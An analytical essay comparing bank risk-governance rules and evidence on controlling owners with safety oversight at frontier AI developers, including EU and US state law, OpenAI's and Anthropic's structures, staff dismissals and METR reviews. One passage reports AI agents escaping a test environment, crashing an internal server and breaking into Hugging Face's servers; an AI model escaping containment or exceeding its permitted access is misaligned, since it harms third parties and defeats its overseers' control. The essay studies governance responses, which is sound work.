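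The Committee's advice on subsidiaries is firmer. It says a subsidiary's board should change a group policy that would harm the sound management of the subsidiary, and a banking group should have risk officers at its subsidiaries as well as a group CRO. If a parent told its subsidiary to put half its deposits into loans to the parent's best customer, the subsidiary's directors should refuse. The Committee doesn't explain how directors who refused would be protected from removal by the parent.

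State ownership creates another conflict, because the government that owns a bank may also supervise it. The Basel Committee recommends that governments keep ownership and supervision fully separate. Otherwise, a finance ministry that wants the bank to make cheap loans to a struggling airline could tell the bank's examiners to overlook those loans.

European guidelines come closest to a test of whether a director is independent of a controlling owner. Under joint guidelines that the EU's banking and securities authorities issued in 2021, a bank should presume that a director is not independent if he or she is a controlling shareholder, represents one or works for one, though the bank can try to persuade its supervisor otherwise. Under separate guidelines, the risk committee of a systemically important bank should have an independent chair and an independent majority. The retired founder who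 could chair an American committee would therefore normally fail the European test. However, a bank wholly owned by another EU bank may not need any independent directors.

None of this changes who elects the directors. In 2014 Britain tried to change that for companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange. If one shareholder controlled at least 30 percent of the votes, independent directors needed a majority of the other shareholders' votes as well as a majority of all votes. If the other shareholders refused, the company could hold a second vote after 90 days that required only a majority of all votes, so the minority could embarrass and delay a controlling owner but not block its candidates.

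### Why an owner might be cautious or reckless

A founder stands to lose more than an ordinary shareholder if the bank fails. In the earlier example, a bank had assets of 100 and debts of 98, and a bet raised the shareholders' expected stake from 2 to 6. Suppose a founder owns the whole bank and also values running it at 10, because of the salary, the influence and the family name. The founder has 12 without the bet and an even chance of 22 or nothing with it, which averages 11, so the founder refuses. If running the bank were worth only 5, the founder would accept, because the bet would raise the expected total from 7 to 8.5.

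A founder whose whole fortune is in the bank has more reason to avoid risk than shareholders with diversified holdings, and can be a CRO's best ally. If a hired chief executive wants to double the bank's property lending, a CRO who can phone the cautious owner may stop the plan faster than any committee could.

Controlling owners are more dangerous to a bank when their control exceeds their share of its losses. Suppose a family owns 51 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of a bank. The family can choose the bank's board but bears only about 26 percent of the bank's losses. If the bank lends 100 to the family's failing hotel business and gets back 60, the family loses about 10 through its bank shares, while its hotels gain 40. The bank's shareholders as a group are worse off, so even a director who cared only about them should refuse the loan. An independent committee would be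 most useful in a case like this, but the family also has the most reason to prevent the bank from having one.

### Evidence on owners and risk

Early American evidence suggested that owners wanted more risk than managers did. *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (Saunders, Strock and Travlos, 1990) found that shareholder-controlled banks took significantly more risk than manager-controlled banks from 1979 to 1982, a period of deregulation. The paper measured control by the share of the bank that its managers owned, so the finding is mainly about managers who think like shareholders, and much less about a family that can overrule the managers.

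In *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) studied when ownership affects how much risk a bank takes. They followed 367 American bank holding companies from 1991 to 1995 and measured risk by how much each company's share price moved from week to week. They estimated each company's franchise value, which is the value of the future profits it would lose if it failed, by comparing the market value of its business with the book value of its tangible assets.

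Ownership was related to risk only at banks with low franchise value. Those banks took more risk if their managers owned shares or if investors holding at least 5 percent had larger stakes. When managers owned some shares, banks with low franchise value took about 50 percent more risk than similar banks with high franchise value. The theory of gambling for resurrection would predict this, because owners with future profits to protect have less reason to gamble.

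But among banks whose managers owned shares, the size of the managers' stake made no difference to risk. The link between ownership and risk came entirely from banks whose managers owned nothing, about 4 percent of the sample. Most of those banks gave managers shares within a year, and their risk then rose. Demsetz and colleagues also describe research by Gorton and Rosen, whose theory predicts that risk will first rise with managers' ownership and then fall. A study that looks for a straight-line relationship could easily miss this pattern.

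Controlling owners are much more common outside the United States. *Governance and Bank Valuation* (Caprio, Laeven and Levine, 2003) found that families or states tend to control banks except in a few countries whose laws protect shareholders very well. Investors valued a bank more highly when its controlling owner had a larger claim on its profits. That fits the hotel example, since an owner who bears more of the bank's losses has less to gain from taking money out of it. But a bank's share price may also be high because it takes risks that benefit shareholders at the deposit insurer's expense.

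*Bank governance, regulation and risk taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009), the best-known international study, covers nearly 300 banks in 48 countries. Banks took more risk where shareholders had more power, and the effect of regulation depended on ownership. Stricter capital rules were associated with lower risk at banks with scattered shareholders, but with higher risk at banks with a powerful enough owner. One explanation is that an owner who has to put more money into a bank wants a higher return and has the power to insist on it. Deposit insurance was associated with more risk only at banks with a large owner who could take advantage of it.

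Laeven and Levine compared banks in very different countries, and owners who like risk may have bought into risky banks rather than made them risky. Still, the results are a reason for caution when copying a rule from one industry to another. A regulator who tested a capital rule only on banks with scattered shareholders would think it worked, and could then increase risk by applying it to banks with dominant owners. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect of risk committees also depends on ownership.

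Later studies look more closely at what kind of owner a bank has. Bellardini, Murro and Previtali (2024), in *Measuring the risk appetite of bank-controlling shareholders*, summarise several of them:

- Barry and colleagues studied 249 European banks from 1999 to 2005. Banks were less risky when families or other banks held shares that investment institutions would otherwise have held. Among listed banks, changes in ownership made no difference.
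- Shehzad and colleagues studied about 500 banks in more than 50 countries from 2005 to 2007, and found better loans and more capital at banks with concentrated ownership.
- Haw and colleagues found the opposite for solvency, with a higher risk of insolvency at banks with concentrated ownership.
- Iannotta and colleagues found that state-owned banks were less likely to default than private ones, but only because governments stood behind them. Their underlying business was riskier.

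The result for state-owned banks shows the need to check who bears the losses, because a state bank can look safe to its depositors while taxpayers carry the risk.

Bellardini and colleagues also built their own measure from data on 76 listed banks in the eurozone and the UK from 2008 to 2017. They multiplied each large shareholder's stake by a weight based on the shareholder's credit rating, so a 30 percent stake counted for more if the owner was a company with a weak rating than if it was a government with a strong one. Banks with riskier owners were more profitable but had less capital and set aside smaller reserves. They did not have more bad loans. A credit rating is an odd measure of an owner's appetite for risk, but it reflects the danger that an owner short of money will look to the bank for help.

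The studies conflict partly because controlling owners, such as a cautious family, an indebted parent company or a government, have little in common beyond their voting control. The studies also compare owners rather than committees, so they can't show whether a risk committee does less when an owner picks its members. The best evidence on that question comes from individual banks.

### Banco Espírito Santo

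The Espírito Santo family controlled Banco Espírito Santo, one of Portugal's largest banks, through a chain of holding companies. Ricardo Salgado, a family member, ran the bank for more than two decades and was also a leading figure in the family's wider group. A review that the Bank of Portugal began in 2013 led to the discovery that Espírito Santo International, a Luxembourg company near the top of the chain, had hidden more than €1 billion of debt. The bank had been selling that company's debt to its own customers.

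The central bank ordered the bank to separate itself from the rest of the group. On 30 July 2014 the bank announced a loss of about €3.6 billion for the first half of the year, part of which the central bank blamed on transactions that broke its orders. The central bank suspended the directors responsible for risk, compliance and audit, and took away the voting rights of the family's holding company. On 3 August it moved the bank's sound business to a new bank, Novo Banco, with €4.9 billion from the country's resolution fund.

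The bank's risk staff could measure what it had lent to the family's companies, but they had no power to audit the bank's parent companies, where the false accounts were. Any warning they sent up the hierarchy would have reached Salgado or directors who served alongside him. The central bank, unlike a risk committee, could suspend the owner's votes, but by the time it did, the losses had destroyed most of the bank's capital.

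### Greensill Bank

Greensill Bank, in Bremen, Germany, belonged to Greensill Capital, the finance company of the Australian entrepreneur Lex Greensill. The bank took deposits from savers and towns across Germany and used much of the money to buy claims on future payments from its parent's clients. The most important client was GFG Alliance, the group of the steel businessman Sanjeev Gupta. In March 2021 the German supervisor, BaFin, froze the bank's business after an audit in which the bank could not prove that claims it had bought from GFG existed. BaFin then filed for the bank's insolvency, and German deposit protection schemes paid out nearly €3 billion. Towns lost several hundred million euros because the schemes did not cover them.

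A risk officer at the bank could have asked to see the invoices behind the claims, refused to support their valuation, or gone to BaFin. EU law also barred the bank from removing its head of risk without its supervisory board's approval. But shareholders elect that board, and the bank's only shareholder was the company that benefited from the purchases. The approval requirement protects a risk officer only if some directors might oppose the dismissal, and a sole owner can elect a board with no such directors. Of the three options, only going to BaFin did not depend on the owner.

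### A founder without control, and a family bank that survived

A founder can dominate a bank without holding a controlling stake. Vernon Hill founded Metro Bank in London in 2010 and chaired its board, but he held only a small share of the votes. The bank paid his wife's architecture firm to design its branches. In January 2019 it admitted that it had given some commercial loans too low a risk weight, which made its capital look stronger than it was. Its share price collapsed, investors pressed for change, and Hill left that October. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank about £5.4 million. Because Hill lacked a controlling stake, other shareholders could help push him out after the bank's controls failed, whereas at a controlled bank they could only have sold their shares.

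First Citizens, in North Carolina, is a reason not to assume that family control ends badly. The Holding family has led it since the 1930s and keeps its influence through a class of shares with 16 votes each. When First Citizens bought most of what remained of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, Frank Holding Jr. was its chief executive and chair, and his sister and brother-in-law were senior executives. Both companies had more than $100 billion in assets and had to follow the same rules on risk committees and CROs.

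First Citizens fits the theory that a family with much of its wealth and reputation in one bank will want it to last. But the bank also had far more insured deposits than Silicon Valley Bank, which would have made it safer under any owner. Its risk committee can question the family's plans, and Regulation YY stops the executives' close relatives from chairing the committee. No public record shows the committee and the family disagreeing over a major risk, so it is impossible to tell whether the committee restrained the family or the family never wanted to gamble.

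## Risk oversight at frontier AI developers today

As of December 2026, no law in force appears to require a frontier AI developer to have a chief risk officer (CRO) or a board risk committee. An EU code comes close to requiring them, but companies can comply in other ways. California and New York mostly leave developers to design their own governance. The strongest formal checks are specific to two companies. OpenAI has a committee that can stop the release of a model, and an independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. But none of the five developers described here appears to have published a rule that requires management to get directors' consent before dismissing senior safety staff.

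### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. Companies can sign a July 2025 code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties, or show that they comply by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

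The safety and security chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one executive, such as a CRO, who has no responsibility for research or products.
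- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

This arrangement is the banks' three lines of defence with a board committee above them. Suppose a head of research wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. They are responsible for the risk that criminals will use it. The CRO's staff test how much the model would help criminals, an auditor checks whether those tests were adequate, and the committee oversees the process.

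The code is weaker than the bank rules on what happens when these people disagree. It gives the auditor a line to the board but does not expressly give one to the CRO, and it does not require directors to approve the CRO's dismissal. It mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as an example of a healthy risk culture. It is more specific about resources, requiring the board to oversee whether risk staff get enough people, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team waiting for spare chips may not finish its tests before release.

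### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the company decides what they are, so it could comply without a board risk committee or a chief risk officer.

The law is more specific about whistleblowing. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and must send officers and directors a summary of the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person. These reports give the board information that does not depend on the chief executive.

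New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the text closer to California's law. The Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, so employees rely on the state's general labour law. It creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers.

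Laws that hold companies to their published promises also give them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the new framework is narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the new one it "may" seek their input. The new framework also applies largely to released models, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models still in testing. The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, but California's penalties apply to breaches of the newer one.

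### Five developers compared

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' safety frameworks with the EU code in November 2025. The table's information on safety roles at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from the frameworks of that time, while its information on OpenAI's and Anthropic's ownership and boards comes from more recent documents.

| Company | Board-level body | Senior safety role | Reports to, and removable by | Who controls the votes |
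|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff | Company leadership, with oversight from the committee | The nonprofit, which appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Anthropic | The full board, most of it elected by a trust | Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, but the officer must tell the board about serious breaches of the safety policy | The trust for most board seats; the founders for most other matters once the company lists its shares |
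| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's audit and compliance committee, which has a general risk role | AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg | Management | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee, which has a general risk role | No officer named in the framework; senior leaders decide on releases | Management | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 percent |
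| xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | None named in the framework | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Management | Elon Musk |

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also controls the shareholder vote. A safety officer who lost an argument with Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk could appeal only to directors he can replace. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control the vote but neither is chief executive, so a safety officer could at least appeal to them.

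In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A chief executive would find it hard to dismiss a co-founder, so Kaplan had more standing than most bank CROs. But a chief science officer helps direct the research that creates the risk. To follow the EU code's division of roles, Anthropic would have to give the monitoring role to someone else.

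### OpenAI's safety committee

Two state attorneys general secured much of the legal protection that OpenAI's committee has. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the original nonprofit. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to avoid an objection from the state.

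Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract effectively gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all the board's meetings and see its papers. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

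The most unusual provision requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which American bank risk committees can put first. But OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", so the company could still treat a difficult decision as a commercial one.

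Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He recalled no pushback. Public evidence of this kind is rare for bank risk committees. It would be more informative if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found several weaknesses. The committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known dedicated staff. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people who could remove the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. OpenAI had promised both states that it would add a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The deadline was one year after the restructuring, or late October 2026,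 according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). With less than two months left, OpenAI had not named anyone.

An incident that summer shows why staff and information matter. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

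The committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it covered these tests. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in June and early July. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its right to halt a release in response to them, just as Wells Fargo's directors could not act on firings they had not heard about.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

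Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and one of them, Ben Bernanke, chaired the Federal Reserve when it proposed its risk committee rule. A separate group has power over most shareholder votes.

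Just before the sale, Anthropic will issue a special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic will therefore be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The sale had not begun when Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) on 17 November.

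In October, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but one of the four was vacant, which left it without a majority. The trust had elected three directors and other shareholders had elected three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which is based on the company's certificate of incorporation. If the trust's three directors had opposed a model release and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have decided the matter. The trust can restore its majority by filling the vacant seat.

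The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can replace directors who approve something reckless, but it cannot itself stop a training run.

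Anthropic's directors have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's public purpose, and the prospectus describes no exception for safety. A director who approved a risky but profitable model could defend the decision as a reasonable balance.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

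News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

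The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

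Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the investigation's findings. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even to a safety organisation. But OpenAI has given few details, and the people it dismissed were in contact with its outside investigator. That could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to METR even if the dismissals were fair.

After losing their jobs, the researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The memorandum with California does not give the committee a say in dismissing safety staff, and neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said that the committee reviewed these dismissals beforehand.

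California's SB 53 may not protect safety staff who take their concerns to private evaluators such as METR. The law protects those who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act, but it does not mention private evaluators. Developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators to check their safety claims, so the law leaves a gap where employees have the most information to share.

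### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

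The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR, which had access to this version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

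The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own estimate for October was also about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Because the threshold also covers progress the company expects, a developer at 1.97 and still speeding up would struggle to argue that it had not reached the threshold.

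METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had presented a close call as settled in its own favour. Anthropic sets the threshold, measures itself against it and can revise it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. Similarly, at Silicon Valley Bank, the people who had exceeded the limit also controlled how it was measured.

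The review worked partly because METR could see the private figures, but it did so on Anthropic's terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR could still tell readers that redactions had been made and whether they affected its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report, but it removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

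Anthropic's trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its share filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outside scrutiny may have helped, given the timing, but Anthropic had warned investors earlier that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

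### Anthropic's decision to delay training

The clearest recent case of restraint at a frontier developer came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November 2026, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

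A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the share filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay went further than that reading suggested, and it came while the company was trying to sell shares, when investors would normally want to hear about growth. The delay may have little effect because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

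OpenAI's management has also shown restraint. In the summer it paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Executives at both companies were willing to accept some delay for safety, which might be surprising given the bank cases, but they also chose how long the delays would last. Nothing Anthropic has published appears to require its board or its trust to agree before training resumes in January.

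## Which bank requirements would work at an AI developer

An AI developer could easily adopt several bank rules. It could appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) with no responsibility for research or products, let the CRO meet the directors without the chief executive present, and require the directors' consent before anyone dismisses the CRO. But these arrangements have little effect when the directors agree with management. Banks have supervisors who can inspect them, restrict their growth or close them, but American AI developers have no regular supervisor with similar powers.

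### Proposals to borrow from banks

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies banks' three lines of defence to an AI company. In its sample organisation chart, the research and product teams are the first line, the second line includes a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and internal audit is the third line.

Schuett hoped the three lines of defense model would expose dangers that each team had assumed another was handling, and procedures that did not work in practice. It would also give part-time directors a source of information other than the executives. But Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the model reduces risk, and warned that results from other industries might not apply to companies built around research.

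In a survey published in 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed safety practices. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every practice, including having a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and internal audit. Agreement with all 50 doesn't show which practices matter most, and the survey collected opinions, not evidence that the practices work.

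Schuett also argued for auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues suggested that these auditors could test the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including who can override a decision not to release. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer. An auditor at OpenAI, for example, could have asked who had to be told about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

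*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would keep the CRO out of risk decisions. Senior managers would each own particular risks and decide what to do about them, while the CRO ran the risk management process and challenged their choices. This would avoid the problem of a CRO being reluctant to criticise a decision they had approved. As at most banks, the CRO would have no veto.

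Some proposals from 2026 borrow from bank regulation more broadly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests that governments and companies test an early warning system for dangers inside developers, together with safety buffers modelled on those that regulators built for banks after 2008. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest developers submit their governance, risk monitoring and safeguards to private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

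Anthropic has proposed that covered companies name a corporate officer primarily responsible for carrying out their safety framework. That would make it harder for executives to blame one another after a failure, but the officer could still be the person who runs the research.

### Why sceptics expect paperwork

Schuett summarises the objections of critics who think the three lines of defence give a false sense of security. As happened at Wells Fargo, people who share responsibility for a risk may each leave it to the others, and risk staff may not notice that they see only what the business chooses to show them.

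A company can also add the right titles without giving anyone more power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' published documents on questions such as whether the company has a risk officer with enough resources. The Emirati company G42 got 25 percent on that question because its framework mentions similar roles, and zero on whether it has a committee that advises management on risk. These scores are useful for comparing promises, but a developer could raise its score by rewriting the document, much as a bank can satisfy an examiner with a well-worded charter.

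Some legal scholars object on more political grounds. Wishnick cites Urska Velikonja's argument that board reforms often displace rules about what companies may do. Politicians can claim to have acted, and companies can accept a new committee more easily than a ban. American AI laws give some reason to worry about this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

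Many people would therefore rather restrain developers from outside. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a licensing system and a regulator that can prohibit dangerous capabilities. Even OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* accepts that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

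Outside rules have a further advantage when developers are racing one another. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, and may lose customers and then investors. A CRO who persuades one company to delay a release gives its rivals an advantage. If every developer had to run the same tests, none would fall behind the others by running them.

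Outside rules could apply to particular uses of AI or to particular models, but both approaches have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on uses can burden developers heavily by deterring their customers. Rules on models have the wrong target, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. Both drawbacks are reasons to regulate the company as a whole, which would require the regulator to examine how the company makes decisions.

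Wishnick defends governance rules at banks partly as preparation for stronger rules. Governance rules can provide evidence of which reforms work before Congress next legislates, and can create a group of directors and risk staff who regard restraint as normal. They could do the same at AI developers, provided that somebody collects that evidence and legislators do not treat a new committee as sufficient.

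### Who bears the losses

AI developers have no deposit insurance. Their investors can lose everything they put in, so they have more reason than insured depositors to watch what the company does. But they will watch for dangers to their investment, and an AI system could do far more damage than the developer could pay for.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has no debt. Its new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and the filters meant to stop criminals from using it are not yet reliable and would take six weeks to fix. Releasing the model now would add $5 billion to the company's value, but it would also create a 1 in 200 chance of a cyberattack that causes $2 trillion of damage. If that happened, the courts would make the company pay until it had nothing left.

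| | Expected effect of releasing now |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | Gain of about $2.5 billion |
| Outsiders, after compensation | Loss of $7.5 billion |
| Everyone together | Loss of about $5 billion |

Shareholders gain almost $5 billion on average from the early release, and their expected loss from the attack is $2.5 billion, because they cannot lose more than the $500 billion the company is worth. Outsiders bear the remaining $1.5 trillion of damage. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the chance of an attack. If it were above about 1 in 100, shareholders would expect to lose more than they gained and would want to wait. Between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 100, they would favour early release even though shareholders and outsiders combined would expect to lose more than they gained.

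The bank in the earlier example gambled only when it had little capital. This developer's shareholders favour the gamble even though the company is in excellent financial health, so a capital requirement would not solve the problem. In practice, courts might find it hard to link an attack to one model, which would further reduce the shareholders' expected loss.

If a CRO explained these odds to directors whose duty is to shareholders, the directors would have a reason to approve the release. OpenAI's directors would have a reason to refuse, because they must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The directors' duty is therefore at least as important as the CRO's access to them.

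### A supervisor with the right to inspect

Bank supervisors can demand internal documents, question staff and attend meetings. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Such access does not guarantee that supervisors will act, as Silicon Valley Bank showed. It was one of three banks that regulators closed in the spring of 2023, which were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*).

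In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving AI supervisors similar access and the power to delay releases and order changes. They could start by collecting information and sharing good practice, and intervene more as they learned. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the rules less predictable for companies and gives officials room to act arbitrarily.

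The number of supervisors would be manageable. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six American companies at the frontier, so teams as large as the Fed's would require at most about 120 people in total. Supervisors would have to watch development as well as releases, since some of the worst dangers could come from models that a company uses only internally.

Hiring supervisors would be harder. Wills worries that they will defer to companies that know more and pay much better. Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees American brokers under government supervision. The industry would fund it, so it could pay market wages and recruit more easily, but every member company would have a seat on its board, which would make it somewhat less independent.

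The FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors instead. Its provision on their incentives is sensible. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But assessors can only report that a release is dangerous, not stop it, and ARI, an advocacy group, argues that they can never replace a government's authority to act.

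### Risks that fit into limits

A bank can check whether its risk estimates are accurate. If a trading desk's losses are expected to exceed its one-day value-at-risk on 1 percent of days, that should happen two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. If it happens 15 times, the model is wrong. Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank still evaded their risk limits by changing the limits or the way they measured the risk.

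AI developers cannot check estimates of catastrophic risk this way. Suppose a developer promises to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 percent, but the true chance is 10 percent. It would have a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, so doing so would not show that it had kept within its limit.

Campos and colleagues try to address this problem by linking the overall limit to things a company can measure. In their invented example, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on a test of hacking skill must reach a certain level of security, which is meant to keep the yearly risk of a $500 million loss below 1 percent. If the developer cannot do so, it has to stop development until it can. They acknowledge that nobody can yet establish the link between test scores and real losses with much confidence.

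The second half of this rule is more promising than the first. A developer can measure whether its filters block 95 percent of test attacks even if it does not know how much damage the other 5 percent would do. A breach also has an automatic consequence, which the limits at Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank lacked. However, someone outside the team has to choose the tests, or the developer can pass by making them easier.

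Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the acceptable level of risk, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The FRONTIER Act's test is instead whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A chief executive who expects a model to speed up medical research could argue that almost any risk passes that test.

### People to do the job

Banks can recruit CROs from other banks, consulting firms and supervisory agencies. The evidence on whether such experience makes a bank safer is mixed.

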